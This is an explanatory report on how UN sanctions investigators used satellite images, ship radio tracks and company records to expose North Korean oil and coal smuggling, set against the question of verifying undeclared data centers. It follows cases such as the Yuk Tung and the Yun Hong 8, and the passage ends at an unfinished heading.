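# Satellite imagery and ship tracking in North Korea sanctions investigations, and whether similar methods could find undeclared data centers

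## What do the sanctions forbid at sea, and who was watching?

The United Nations sanctions on North Korea restrict trade, finance, travel and shipping, and every UN member must apply them. The Security Council first imposed them in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and tightened them as further nuclear and missile tests followed. In the *Chair's statement* (2024), the chair of the 1718 Committee, which oversees the sanctions, called them the most comprehensive UN sanctions then in place and said their ultimate goal was a peaceful settlement through dialogue.

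From 2009 to 2024, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea ("the Panel"), a small group of specialists, investigated sanctions violations without being able to enter the country. For violations at sea, it used satellite and aerial images, ships' radio signals, company records and whatever material governments chose to share. Readers can judge from its reports how much outsiders can establish about a state that will not admit them. Outsiders would face the same problem if states agreed to declare their large data centers and one of them left a site off its list.

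### The rules on coal, transfers and oil

For their first decade, the sanctions mainly targeted weapons. Hugh Griffiths (2019), then the Panel's coordinator, said in a *Written Statement* to the US Congress that until March 2016 they consisted of an arms embargo and a ban on nuclear and missile technology. North Korea then carried out three nuclear tests and many missile launches in under two years, and the Council responded by limiting ordinary trade. In March 2016 it restricted coal exports, except for sales made solely for people's livelihoods, and that November it set a cap on exports. Three resolutions in 2017 went much further, and the Panel's later work at sea is based on them.

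The Council adopted resolution 2371 unanimously on 5 August 2017, with China and Russia voting in favour. It bans North Korea from selling or transferring coal, iron or iron ore to anyone, and requires all states to stop their nationals and ships from procuring them (UN, 2017). Coal had been the country's largest source of external revenue, according to the law firm Steptoe. The ban no longer allows a quota or a livelihood exemption. The one exception is for foreign coal passing through the North Korean port of Rajin, provided the exporting state has credible information about its origin and notifies the committee in advance. Russia has a rail link to Rajin for this purpose. An investigator therefore has to prove where the coal in a shipment came from, but not how much of it there was.

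The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2375* on 11 September 2017, after North Korea's largest nuclear test. Paragraph 11 requires every state to forbid its nationals, its companies and ships flying its flag from taking part in ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels. These are transfers of cargo between two vessels at sea or at anchor instead of in port. The ban covers any goods going to or from North Korea, so a foreign tanker that pumps diesel into a North Korean one breaks the rule even if the country has not used up its oil allowance. The ban does not cover a transfer between two foreign ships, even if one of them later delivers the fuel to North Korea. Investigators have to treat that delivery as a breach of the separate limits on oil.

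Those limits changed twice in four months. Resolution 2375 allowed North Korea two million barrels of refined petroleum products, such as diesel and kerosene, a year from January 2018. After North Korea launched its largest missile up to then, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017), adopted on 22 December, cut the figure to 500,000 barrels per calendar year. Crude oil has a separate ceiling of four million barrels, or 525,000 tons, every twelve months. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), its report on 2018, describes a single illegal transfer of 57,623 barrels, about 11.5 per cent of the yearly allowance for refined products.

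Under the cap on refined products, any state that supplies them must notify the committee every thirty days of the amount and of everyone involved in the transaction. The committee's secretary alerts all UN members when the total reaches 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the cap. At 95 per cent, all deliveries must stop until the end of the year. The committee publishes the figures by month and by supplying country.

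This is a reasonable way to manage honest suppliers, but the count includes only what suppliers report, and nobody reports a smuggled cargo. The official total can therefore be well below 500,000 barrels in a year when actual imports are far above that. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts*, the Panel's last report put imports at probably two or three times the cap by the end of September 2023. Smuggled oil can trigger the cut-off only if somebody estimates the missing barrels and persuades the committee to accept the estimate.

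### Why a cargo changes ships at sea

Ships often transfer cargo offshore for ordinary reasons. A large tanker may sit too deep in the water to enter a harbour, so it unloads into smaller tankers. Traders also split or combine cargoes at sea, and vessels refuel from supply ships. A picture of two tankers side by side is therefore not evidence of a crime unless something else identifies them.

Smugglers transfer cargo between ships at sea because this keeps the sale out of port records at both ends. A foreign tanker can load fuel legally in one country, give a false destination, meet a North Korean tanker offshore and sail home, without either ship entering the other country's ports. With coal, moving the cargo to another ship also helps to disguise where it came from.

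The law gives another reason to do this far from land, because a state's powers over a suspect ship shrink with distance from the coast. Resolution 2397 requires a state to seize, inspect and impound a ship in its ports if it has reasonable grounds to believe the ship took part in a prohibited activity, and allows it to do the same in its territorial waters. On the high seas, under resolution 2375, a warship or other government vessel can inspect a ship only with the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. If the flag state refuses, it must order the ship into a suitable port for inspection. If it neither consents nor gives that order, the committee is to consider sanctioning the ship, which can keep sailing in the meantime.

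Much therefore depends on the flag state. Many of the ships in this trade fly a flag of convenience, meaning that their owners have registered them in a country with which they have no real connection, usually because its register is open to foreigners, cheap and lightly supervised. The UN Panel of Experts described transfers of petroleum by such ships as a primary method of evasion, and in early 2019 it was investigating more than 50 vessels and 160 associated companies. It judged that the flag states monitored their own ships extremely poorly. The Council had told these states to remove offending ships from their registers, which they can do only if they know what the ships are doing.

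### The Panel and its powers

The Council created the Panel on 12 June 2009 through resolution 1874 and renewed it every year until 2024. It had eight members (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). According to the UN, the Secretary-General appointed them, in consultation with the 1718 Committee, for their knowledge of fields such as nuclear technology, missiles, customs, finance and maritime transport.

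The 1718 Committee is named after the 2006 resolution that set it up. All fifteen members of the Security Council sit on it, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The Panel worked under the Committee's direction. It could recommend ships and companies for the sanctions list but could not add them itself, and the Committee discussed its reports before they went to the Council. The Panel usually produced two reports a year. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, counts twenty in fifteen years, the last of them 615 pages long.

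The Panel had no way to compel states to answer its questions. The Council only "urged" them to cooperate, and encouraged them to answer the Panel's letters promptly and to invite it to inspect goods they had seized. Former members described in NK Pro's *How the UN Panel of Experts on the DPRK compares to other investigative panels* how the Panel made its inquiries. (DPRK is the UN's abbreviation for North Korea's official name.) The coordinator could sign and send a letter without every colleague's agreement, which the sister panel on Iran could not do, though some governments later pressed to restrict the number and type of requests. One former member recalled sending inquiries to North Korea's mission in New York by courier, to have proof of delivery, and never receiving a reply. North Korea does not recognise the Panel, the Committee or the Council's right to sanction it.

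The Panel could travel only to third countries. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, its finance expert from 2015 to 2019, told NK Pro that the countries most implicated in violations had little reason to invite it. Some did open their ports to the Panel, which inspected seized ships from the banned coal trade and found that their owners had tricked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, into giving the ships new identities.

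The Panel also used commercial data, including ship tracks from Windward, a maritime-intelligence company, although former members recalled that the budget for satellite images and database subscriptions was tight. In 2019 the Panel complained that continuing cyberattacks were hampering its reporting.

It is harder to say how independent the members were. Kleine-Ahlbrandt told Wit (2024), in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, that governments pressed members to follow national positions, and that experts seconded by their own governments were more exposed to this pressure. In her account it grew worse around 2019, when the United States tried to install a former representative of its own on the Committee and China replaced its expert with an official who answered directly to the foreign ministry. She thought the quality of the work had held up, but that growing pressure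 from governments had made the reports shorter and more diluted. Members could save only some of the lost material, she said, by putting it in the annexes. This is one insider's view, and the former Chinese and Russian members declined to be interviewed for NK Pro's series.

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the Panel for another year; thirteen members of the Council voted in favour and China abstained. The Panel ended on 30 April. According to the UN account of the meeting, the Russian representative accused the Panel of spreading biased information and assessing poor-quality photographs. The American representative replied that Russia wanted to silence the Panel because it had begun to report on Russia's own violations.

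The veto left the sanctions in place. They have no expiry date, states are still legally bound to apply them, and the 1718 Committee still exists. The committee amended its sanctions list as recently as 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). Eleven governments now monitor compliance from outside the UN, under an arrangement they describe in MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026).

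### How a ship identifies itself

Most of what an investigator knows about a distant ship comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. It was designed to prevent collisions, but receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the broadcasts, and companies sell the resulting tracks. International Maritime Organization rules require larger ships on international voyages to keep AIS on.

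The crew can switch off the transmitter or enter false details, so the signal is reliable only if they are honest. A period in which nobody receives a ship's signal is an AIS gap, and broadcasting a false identity or position is AIS spoofing. A gap can have innocent causes, such as poor reception or a captain worried about pirates. But in resolution 2397 the Council asked states to keep a closer watch on North Korean vessels that switch off AIS to hide their movements.

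An AIS message carries two numbers that identify a ship. One is the IMO number, which has seven digits and stays with the hull for life, even if the ship's name, owner or flag changes. It is the most reliable way to identify a ship, which is why the owners of the seized coal ships obtained new IMO numbers for them.

The other is the MMSI (Maritime Mobile Service Identity), a nine-digit radio identity that the flag state issues and whose first digits normally indicate the country. It changes when the ship changes flag, and the old number may pass to another vessel. The UN Panel of Experts warned that this can make one ship appear to be in two places at once. A track built from MMSI numbers alone may therefore join the voyages of two ships or split one ship's voyage in two.

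### What satellites can see

Analysts use satellite images to check what a ship broadcasts about itself. Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers a width of about 30 centimetres or less on the ground. At that resolution, an analyst can measure a ship's length and compare its deck layout with known photographs, but can seldom read the name on the hull.

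Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A steel hull usually shows up as a bright shape on dark water. The image has no colour or legible lettering, so radar is better at detecting a ship than at identifying it.

A thermal image records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it shows differences in their temperature. Satellites can take thermal images by day or night, but clouds block the view.

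All these satellites pass over a given place only at intervals, known as the revisit time, so two ships can meet, pump fuel and part between passes. Thermal images are also much coarser than optical ones. The thermal sensor on the newest Landsat satellites, which the US government runs and whose images are free, has a resolution of 100 metres. At that resolution, a small tanker may take up less than one pixel, while a large building that gives off waste heat can cover several.

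## How do investigators find a ship that has stopped broadcasting?

Investigators take the last position the ship broadcast before the gap and the first one after it, work out where it could have sailed in between, and search satellite images of those waters. If they find a vessel of the right size, they compare it with known photographs of the ship and check its identity against registry and port records. None of these steps is conclusive alone. In the Panel's better cases, an AIS gap, an image and a document from a third party all fit the same voyage.

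### From an AIS gap to a search area

Investigators can look up AIS gaps in commercial databases, and the location of a gap is often more informative than its length. In its midterm report, the UN Panel of Experts (2020) observed that few foreign ships, if any, appeared to transmit AIS in North Korean waters. Suspect ships stopped transmitting on the way in and resumed after leaving. The tanker Diamond 8 stopped transmitting for 14 days in February 2020 and for 10 days in March, both times while heading north through the Yellow Sea. Its February voyage closely resembled one in October 2019, when it had delivered fuel to Nampo, the main port on the west coast. Images from an unnamed UN member state later showed the ship at Nampo in both February and March.

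An implausible track is another warning sign. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* gives the example of a tanker that appears to sail over land. It also uses satellite images to plot the real journey of the New Konk, which broadcast a fraudulent one in 2023, from a bay in south-eastern China to the North Korean coast.

The length of the gap in broadcasts limits how far the ship can have gone. At 12 knots, a ship covers 288 nautical miles, or about 530 kilometres, in a day. The North Korean coal ship Jin Hung 9 stopped transmitting on 16 April 2020 and started again near Shidao, in China, nine days later. The Panel calculated that the passage between the two points takes about two days at 12 knots, so the ship had about a week to spare. The places it could have visited at that speed lie within an ellipse on the chart, where the distances from any point to the two broadcast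 positions add up to no more than about 2,600 nautical miles, or nine days' sailing.

A week was long enough for the ship to sail further south to the waters off Ningbo and Zhoushan and unload. A Member State's image from about 20 April showed it anchored there, near a floating crane and a barge that appeared to hold coal. Its AIS data also showed it sitting higher in the water after the gap, as a ship does once it has unloaded. The case depends mainly on the image, because the timing shows only that the trip was possible and crews enter the hull's depth in the water themselves.

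The area a silent ship could have reached is too large to search at high resolution. After one day at 12 knots, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 890,000 square kilometres. The sharpest satellites photograph a strip roughly 13 kilometres wide, so covering that circle would take more than 5,000 square images of that width. After two days, it would take four times as many. Investigators therefore begin with the few places where a smuggler has a reason to be, such as coal docks, oil terminals and known anchorages.

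Investigators can also track the ship that the silent one is going to meet. The Diplomat's *Anatomy of a North Korean Coal Smuggling Operation* (2020) traced a September 2019 voyage on which the Jin Hung 9 sent no AIS signal. The larger Chinese ship it was going to meet, the Yun Zhou 9, did leave an AIS track. A satellite image from the American company Planet Labs confirmed one of the Yun Zhou 9's port calls, and satellite images that a Member State gave the Panel show the two ships near the Chinese port of Lianyungang on 5 September.

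### How much detail the images hold

The table gives approximate best-case figures for some of the main systems. All are commercial except Sentinel-1, which the European Union runs and whose images are free.

| System | Type | Resolution | Revisit time | Pixels along a 100-metre hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanetScope (Planet Labs) | Optical | 3 m | About a day | 33 |
| SkySat (Planet Labs) | Optical | 0.5 m | A day or less, to order | 200 |
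| Pléiades Neo (Airbus) | Optical | 0.3 m | A day or less, to order | 333 |
| WorldView Legion (Vantor, formerly Maxar) | Optical | 0.3 m | A day or less, to order | 333 |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | 20 m | 6 to 12 days | 5 |

In an image with 3-metre pixels, a ship 100 metres long and 16 metres wide is 33 pixels long and about 5 wide, or fewer than 180 pixels in all. With 0.5-metre pixels, it is 200 long and 32 wide, or about 6,400 pixels, 36 times as many. The coarser image shows that a ship is there and whether its hatches are open, while the sharper one also shows the bridge, the cranes and the deck layout.

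The sharper systems mostly photograph what customers order, so despite their short revisit times, there may be no picture for a day when nobody placed an order. PlanetScope routinely photographs most land and coastal water, so an analyst can go back and look for a ship that nobody suspected at the time, but it is less useful in the open sea. Investigators can combine the two if they know where to point the camera. *North Korea's Oil Terminals Come Back to Life*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the institute ordered Planet images in August 2021 that showed the Diamond 8 alongside a North Korean tanker at sea.

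In *Recent Activity at Nampo*, Berger (2018) used only 3-metre satellite images to examine two ships that lay with open hatches at Nampo's coal terminal on 24 July 2018. Berger measured them at about 160 and 168 metres, a difference of less than three pixels. Most ships in the North Korean fleet are smaller, so these were more likely to be foreign, but Berger could not identify either one and could only place their arrival between 22 and 24 July. Berger wrote that, with luck, analysts can sometimes identify such a ship by comparing its outline from above with those of nearby vessels that have an AIS gap at the right time.

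### Matching the hull and the name

Length and width are the most useful measurements because they are much harder to change than a ship's paint. In August 2020 a tanker near Dongyin Island was broadcasting a radio identity that had belonged to the Mouson 328. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) suspected that the tanker was really the New Konk. The Mouson 328 is 107.5 metres long and 16.5 metres wide, and the New Konk is 112 metres long and 18.5 metres wide. In an image with 3-metre pixels, the ships differ by one and a half pixels in length and less than one in width, which is too little to tell them apart. With half-metre pixels, they differ by nine pixels in length and four in width. The Panel had a high-resolution image, in which the tanker's hull closely matched the New Konk's.

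Deck layout further reduces the number of possible matches. In 2019 a Member State picked out Chinese coastal barges among the ships loading coal at Nampo by their low superstructures and holds without covers. Paint is weaker evidence, since crews change it and often paint over the name.

Investigators sometimes match an unnamed ship in an image to a track from a few days later. NK News' *One of North Korea's largest cargo ships unloads illicit coal in China* describes a vessel of 175 to 180 metres docked beside a conveyor that led to a coal depot. It left between 7 and 10 March, and on 13 March tracking data showed the Rina, one of North Korea's largest cargo ships. The match is based on size and timing, which is reasonable when few ships are that long but would be weak evidence for a 100-metre coaster.

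The last step is to check the ship's identity against registers, because two ships can share a name. The Panel made an error at this step in March 2020, when it recommended sanctions on a tanker called the Bonvoy 3 for delivering fuel to Nampo and gave its IMO number. A year later it explained in a footnote that there were two ships of that name. According to the Member State that had reported the deliveries, the other ship had made them. The second ship's routes and commercial links fitted that account, and the Panel said it was still investigating both. The images may have been sound, but they had been matched to the wrong IMO number.

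### The Rui Jin, 2019

In its March 2020 report, the UN Panel of Experts (2020) described in unusual detail the case of the Rui Jin, a Palau-flagged cargo ship carrying sand. Resolution 2397 bans North Korea from exporting earth and stone, which the Panel reads as including sand.

After a company called Optimum Peace bought the ship on 19 June 2019, the ship repeatedly left a Chinese port, stopped transmitting AIS for a considerable period, started again in international waters and returned to China to unload. Satellite images from one of these gaps indicated that it had gone to Sinchang, on North Korea's east coast, to load river sand. A Member State suspected the ship of delivering North Korean sand in June, July and October, and gave the Panel images of the route, loading and unloading for the October delivery. The Member State valued a single shipment at about $595,500.

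On 18 November the ship went silent again. This time both its AIS and its long-range identification and tracking system, which reports a ship's position to its flag state by satellite, stopped transmitting. The loss of those reports gave the Palau registry its own reason to worry, and it began looking for the ship on 25 November.

The Rui Jin had last given its destination as Vladivostok, which was a plausible cover story because a ship going there from China passes North Korea's east coast anyway. The registry asked the owners and managers, who said that the ship was at anchor in Vladivostok and that both tracking systems had broken down. It also asked the Vladivostok port authority, which replied that the ship was not there. The harbour master later confirmed this in a letter.

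On 2 December the registry sent the body that coordinates port inspections in the Asia-Pacific region a notice prohibiting the ship from sailing. The next day it found that the Rui Jin was off Ningbo, issued a detention notice and provisionally revoked the ship's certificates. It then had to ask the Ningbo port authority to let the ship in for inspection, and on 12 January 2020 the ship was still anchored outside, waiting. The owners did not appear at the registry's hearing on 21 January, and Palau struck the ship off its register. A new owner had tried to register the ship in Sierra Leone under the name MIR, but after hearing from Palau, Sierra Leone confirmed that the ship was no longer on its register.

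The evidence for the loading came mostly from a government that the Panel did not name. The port's denial came from a Russian authority that had no part in collecting the images, and it showed that the owners had made a false statement. The denial places the ship somewhere other than Vladivostok in November, but not necessarily at Sinchang. Palau considered the denial sufficient when combined with three earlier suspected deliveries and the images from October.

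### The Sen Lin 01, 2018 to 2019

Each gap in the Rui Jin's AIS broadcasts roughly matched one voyage. For the tanker Sen Lin 01, however, Windward's database showed a single gap of more than ten months, from December 2018 to October 2019. Investigators can learn almost nothing from such a long gap about where a ship went or how often.

Images showed where the ship went during the gap in its broadcasts. The Panel reported at least 15 calls at Nampo between January and July 2019, all during that gap, or one every two weeks on average. It had counted ten in its previous report. On 20 August a Member State's satellite image showed the ship in a dry dock at Nampo, so it was using North Korean repair yards as well as delivering fuel. In October, according to a shipping database, North Korea registered the ship under its own flag as the Kwang Chon 2.

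Fifteen is a minimum, because the count leaves out any call that nobody photographed. Some evidence that does not depend on images also supports the case. In December 2019 the maritime administration of Sierra Leone, whose flag the tanker had flown, notified the 1718 Committee that several of its ships, including the Sen Lin 01, had delivered fuel to North Korea. The notification was late under the rules and left out some deliveries that the Panel knew of, but it shows that Sierra Leone accepted that the tanker had made the trip.

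### Counting ships at the Nampo lock gate

The Panel also used images to count ships without identifying them. Ships reach the docks at Nampo through a lock in the West Sea Barrage, a dam across the mouth of the Taedong River, so they collect at a known spot on either side of it. For January to June 2020, the Panel charted estimates of how many ships were anchored at four places on the river: the barrage, the oil terminal and two sets of coal docks. It also charted the number outside the lock gate from May to September.

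Such a chart shows how many ships are waiting, not how much trade takes place. The number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay. Thirty ships at anchor could mean ten arrivals a day that each wait three days, or one arrival a day that waits a month.

During the pandemic, many ships gathered near Nampo even when there was very little trade. According to a Member State, North Korea suspended coal exports from about the end of January 2020 until late March, and dozens of its ships lay at anchor outside the Nampo lock gate during that time. The Panel also saw ships idling along the Taedong. The Member State believed that North Korea had probably barred all foreign ships from entering Nampo from late July, and the Panel thought that North Korean tankers were going out to take fuel from foreign tankers just beyond the gate. A ship outside the gate in February was therefore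 probably stuck, while one there in September might have been doing business.

Counts are better at showing when something changed, and they can give a lower limit if the counting rules are strict. For November and December 2019, the Panel counted coal ships at Nampo only if it could see coal in the hold, and tried not to count any ship twice. It found at least 16 in dock and about 87 at anchor nearby, but had usable images for only 27 of 60 days. Scaling up the 16 in proportion would give about 36, which is probably too many, because a ship that stayed for several days could still have appeared in images taken before or after a cloudy spell. The Panel did not scale up its count and said only that the true number was higher.

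38 North's *Nampo* (2020) found one medium and two large bulk carriers loading coal at the docks on 22 July 2020 and concluded that the illicit trade had probably resumed. That fits the Panel's account of the spring and early summer. But the Panel also found that coal shipments seemed to have largely stopped from late July, so the image would have been misleading as evidence of activity in August.

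### What the method misses

Those 27 usable days out of 60 give a rough idea of how often cloud hides a docked ship. If each day has a 45 per cent chance of being clear, an analyst with one image a day will see a ship that docks for one day 45 per cent of the time. For a stay of two days the figure is about 70 per cent, and for three days 83 per cent. Real figures are likely to be lower, because cloudy days tend to come together.

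Satellite evidence is stronger for port calls than for fuel transfers at sea, because optical satellites miss transfers made at night or between passes. Investigators may still spot the tanker when it unloads. Around the second week of January 2020, a Member State photographed the North Korean tanker Sam Jong 2 at night in the East China Sea with hoses connected to another ship. Nine days later, a satellite image showed it delivering fuel at Nampo.

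In crowded water, analysts can also mistake one ship for another. On 17 June 2020, a Member State identified more than 40 North Korean and associated vessels around Ningbo and Zhoushan, among heavy ordinary traffic. To work out which ship in an image isn't broadcasting, an analyst has to match all the others to their AIS tracks. A ship moving at 12 knots could be about 3.7 kilometres from its last reported position if it sent that signal ten minutes before the image was taken. In a busy anchorage, several other ships may lie within that distance.

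A signal may also be missing because no receiver picked it up. Shore stations receive signals only from ships near the coast. A satellite covers a huge area at once, and where traffic is dense, ships' messages overlap and some are lost. Transmitters break down too. The Panel noted in 2021 that six newly identified tankers all had AIS gaps on the dates when they were in North Korea. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Panel knew of these ships from images that had placed them there. Their gaps do not show how many ships with similar gaps were doing nothing wrong.

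The evidence that North Korea's own fleet goes silent on purpose is stronger. While coal exports were suspended in early 2020, some of its ships legally carried food and fertiliser from China instead. The Panel saw a number of North Korean ships transmitting AIS on voyages to and from Chinese ports in those weeks, including one that had been silent for two years, so their equipment evidently worked.

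### Radar, radio signals and automatic detection

Radar satellites work through cloud and in darkness, but they still pass only at intervals. Rough seas, small islands and offshore structures can also produce echoes that look like ships. At Sentinel-1's resolution, a 100-metre hull is about five pixels long, enough to notice a vessel and estimate its size but not to tell the New Konk from the Mouson 328. Commercial radar satellites can reach a resolution of a metre or finer over small areas, though again mostly when a customer orders the image.

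Radio-frequency satellites detect other signals from a ship, especially its navigation radar. Several satellites flying together receive the same pulse at slightly different times, and a computer uses the differences to calculate where it came from. A crew can also turn off the radar, but this is dangerous at night or in busy water, and many of these transfers happen in those conditions. The position is usually less exact than one from an image, so operators tend to use it to decide where to point a camera.

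In 2025 and 2026, software could routinely do the first search through radar images. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit, runs an image-recognition model over Sentinel-1 data, compares the ships it finds with AIS tracks and publishes the unmatched ones on a free map. This makes a large sea much easier to search, but it does not identify the ships. An unmatched ship may be too small to need AIS, or it may have sent a signal that no one received. Software also cannot find a ship that no satellite passed over. If each of the Sen Lin 01's 15 calls had lasted a day, a radar satellite passing every six days would have imaged two or three of them.

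## How does a photograph at sea become a case against named ships and companies?

A photograph of two tankers joined by hoses can show which ships met and when, but not who owned the fuel, who paid for it, how much was transferred or where it went next. To find out, the Panel had to write to ship registries, owners, managers and traders for documents, and any of them could ignore the request.

Companies can still dispute what the hoses carried. When the UN Panel of Experts asked in 2018 about a transfer between the tanker Shang Yuan Bao and a North Korean ship, the tanker's Taiwanese manager called it "a big misunderstanding" and said the hoses had carried drinking water. A Hong Kong company gave the same explanation for another tanker. The Panel did not have to disprove this, because resolution 2375 bans transfers of any goods to or from North Korean-flagged ships. It had more to prove in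 the cases of the Yuk Tung and the Yun Hong 8, where the ship taking on fuel did not fly North Korea's flag.

### The Yuk Tung and the Ocean Explorer, 2018

On 11 November 2018, a Member State reported a suspected transfer on 28 October between the tankers Ocean Explorer and Yuk Tung. It supplied a photograph in which the ship it called the Yuk Tung had the name Maika and a different IMO number painted on it.

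The case depended on the ship's identity, because selling fuel to the Yuk Tung was unlawful, while selling it to a ship called the Maika might have been lawful. In March the 1718 Committee had banned the Yuk Tung from all ports, ordered the removal of its flag and frozen its owner's assets, following a transfer in January to a North Korean tanker.

The Maika's IMO number belonged to the Hika, a tanker registered in the Comoros. Tracks from Windward showed that a ship in the East China Sea had been broadcasting this number as the Panama-flagged Maika since at least 22 May. On that date the Hika was anchored off Lomé, in West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away, so it could not have been the ship broadcasting as the Maika.

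Scrapping records then showed what had happened to the real Hika. It left the Gulf of Guinea on 24 July and was beached at the Chittagong breaking yards in Bangladesh on 9 October. Nineteen days later, a ship using its number was taking on fuel in the East China Sea.

This proved that the Maika was not the Hika, but not that it was the Yuk Tung. Hull measurements alone could not identify it, because the Yuk Tung and the Hika were sister ships, built by the same yard in the same year to the same design. The scrapping records helped by ruling out the Hika, the ship most easily confused with the Yuk Tung. Another Member State supplied an analysis of images from before and after the disguise. In the later images, the letters "YT" were gone from a painted circle on the funnel, and the name and number on the stern were different.

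The Panel also obtained a certificate that registered the Maika in Equatorial Guinea. The ship therefore had one flag on paper, another in its AIS signal, and a number that belonged to a ship with a third flag. The Panel called the certificate false but could not say whether somebody had forged it or had tricked the registry into issuing it, and Equatorial Guinea did not respond.

On its final voyage, the Hika had broadcast its name as Mahika, which is very close to Maika. The Panel suspected that the two ships' owners might have worked together, and noted that the tankers had traded in similar areas before the Yuk Tung was sanctioned. It was still investigating this when it published its report.

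### Why no tracking platform raised an alert

The usual warning sign was a gap in a ship's AIS transmissions, and by 2018 a minority of oil traders required the ships they dealt with to transmit continuously. The Yuk Tung would have met that requirement. The number it broadcast was not on the sanctions list, and shipping databases listed that number for a real tanker of the same size and design. The name and flag did not match, but ships often change both.

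A search for one IMO number in two places would have exposed the fraud. The Panel later drew both tracks from commercial databases, so the data for such a search existed. The Panel did not explain why the platforms had missed the duplicate. One plausible reason is that reissued MMSIs also create duplicates, so an alert for every duplicate would produce many false alarms.

The disguise also fooled American and Singaporean banks that handled payments for the fuel and a leading British insurer that covered one of the ships. The banks and insurer relied on much the same identity details as the traders did.

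### Who sold the fuel

The Panel traced the sale through the sellers. Hin Leong, a Singapore company that was then the region's leading oil trader, had agreed to supply a known customer, Yuantai Fuel Trading, also in Singapore. People who said they represented Golden Luxury Corporation, which was registered in Belize, had approached Yuantai to buy the fuel. Golden Luxury's address appeared to be inside a shipyard in Keelung, Taiwan. Golden Luxury later gave Yuantai papers suggesting that its own client was a building-materials company in the United Arab Emirates.

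Hin Leong and Yuantai cooperated fully, and Yuantai sent financial records that the Panel could check independently. Golden Luxury did not reply, and nobody produced bank records or other credible evidence that the fuel had gone to the Emirates. The Panel published its unanswered letter to Golden Luxury, although one member objected that it was too sensitive to print without a reply.

The Panel put the transfer at 57,623.491 barrels, worth $5,730,886, or about $99 a barrel. Figures that exact must come from measurements and invoices. An analyst with a photograph can at best estimate a tanker's capacity and judge how full it is from its height in the water.

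The Panel accepted that Hin Leong had not known who the buyer was. It also pointed out that Hin Leong had not adopted a contract clause, suggested by the Panel in May 2018, that required proof of delivery to the final user. East Asian traders usually sold such cargoes "free on board", which made the buyer responsible for the fuel once it crossed the ship's rail, so sellers had little commercial reason to ask where it was going. The Panel argued that these terms would not protect a seller whose customer turned out to be a sanctioned ship.

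The receiving side was much harder to trace. The certificate named the Maika's owner as Virtue Base Development, a Seychelles company that shared a contact address with Vanguard Shipping Safety Management, a firm in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Griffiths, the coordinator, gave Vanguard 24 hours to say who was behind Virtue Base. Vanguard replied that a Mr Lai had asked it in May 2017 to help Virtue Base obtain an IMO company number, and that it could no longer reach him. It said it dealt only with ships' safety, never with cargo or money.

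*Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records*, by Sayari, a firm that sells company data, gives some reason to doubt this account. It links Vanguard to two other tankers accused of supplying North Korean ships. Vanguard managed one of them, the Jin Hye, at the time of the alleged transfer. It also managed a tanker for the company that had leased the other, the Koti. But Vanguard managed 16 ships, 12 of them tankers, in a port close to this trade, so it could have had several customers in the trade without knowing what they did.

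Vanguard also told the Panel that it had broken with the Jin Hye's owner immediately after Taiwanese investigators contacted it in December 2017, but Sayari found from the records that Vanguard had kept one of its management roles until October 2018 and still held another. Such records can be badly out of date, however. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) found that databases still named the previous owner of the tanker New Regent 15 months after that company said it had sold the ship.

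The Panel did not trace the fuel beyond the Yuk Tung's tanks. The ship's disguise and its earlier transfer to a North Korean tanker make North Korea a likely destination, but the case against the sellers did not depend on where the fuel went, because the Yuk Tung was already under sanctions.

### The Yun Hong 8, 2019

The evidence on the Yun Hong 8, a Chinese-flagged tanker, began with its deliveries to North Korea. In March 2020, the UN Panel of Experts reported, citing a Member State, that the tanker had called at Nampo at least ten times between February and October 2019 and delivered refined petroleum. That left the question of where the fuel had come from.

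The Panel identified the ship only by its MMSI, without the more reliable IMO number. Several databases listed the ship as Chinese. On 23 October, a Member State recording one of the ship's transfers called it by radio in Mandarin, and the crew answered and named their home port.

The Member State photographed transfers to the Yun Hong 8 from two tankers in the East China Sea, a South Korean-flagged one on 31 August and an Indian-flagged one on 23 October. The Panel named neither supplier but obtained papers from the owners of both.

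The South Korean tanker's owner had kept signed delivery receipts, discharge reports, photographs of the flow meters and proof of payment for four transfers totalling 4,731 tons of marine gasoil, a diesel-type fuel. The owner had also obtained a written pledge from the Yun Hong 8 about the fuel's final destination, but its reliability depended on the buyer's honesty.

The Indian tanker's owner recorded five transfers between 28 September and 11 November, totalling 6,297 tons. The average was about 1,260 tons per transfer, close to the South Korean tanker's 1,180. One would expect similar averages if both tankers were filling the same ship.

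The Indian tanker's owner at first denied that the photographed transfer had involved the Yun Hong 8. The papers for 23 October, including a delivery receipt, named the Yun Hong 18 instead. The owner then questioned the tanker's captain and withdrew the denial. The false name had a commercial motive. The Yun Hong 8 had collided with the tanker during an earlier transfer, and the owner had forbidden any more. A representative of the company that had chartered the tanker was on board and pressed the captain to continue. The captain supplied paint so the Yun Hong 8's crew could change its name to Yun Hong 18, and had the false name entered in all the documents.

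The owner said the captain was worried about the collision ban, not sanctions. The Panel observed that the captain had already been warned. On 20 October he had reported that an American monitoring craft had circled his ship twice, and he later reported that it was broadcasting warnings about the North Korea sanctions every few hours. Two more transfers to the Yun Hong 8 followed on 11 November.

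The same owner's information helped with another case. On 27 October a Member State recorded the tanker Hua Shun 168 making a transfer with what was probably a disguised North Korean tanker. The Panel found that the Hua Shun 168 had also met the Indian tanker on 25, 26 and 28 October, and that some of the same people had arranged both sets of deals.

### Was China right that the information was inaccurate?

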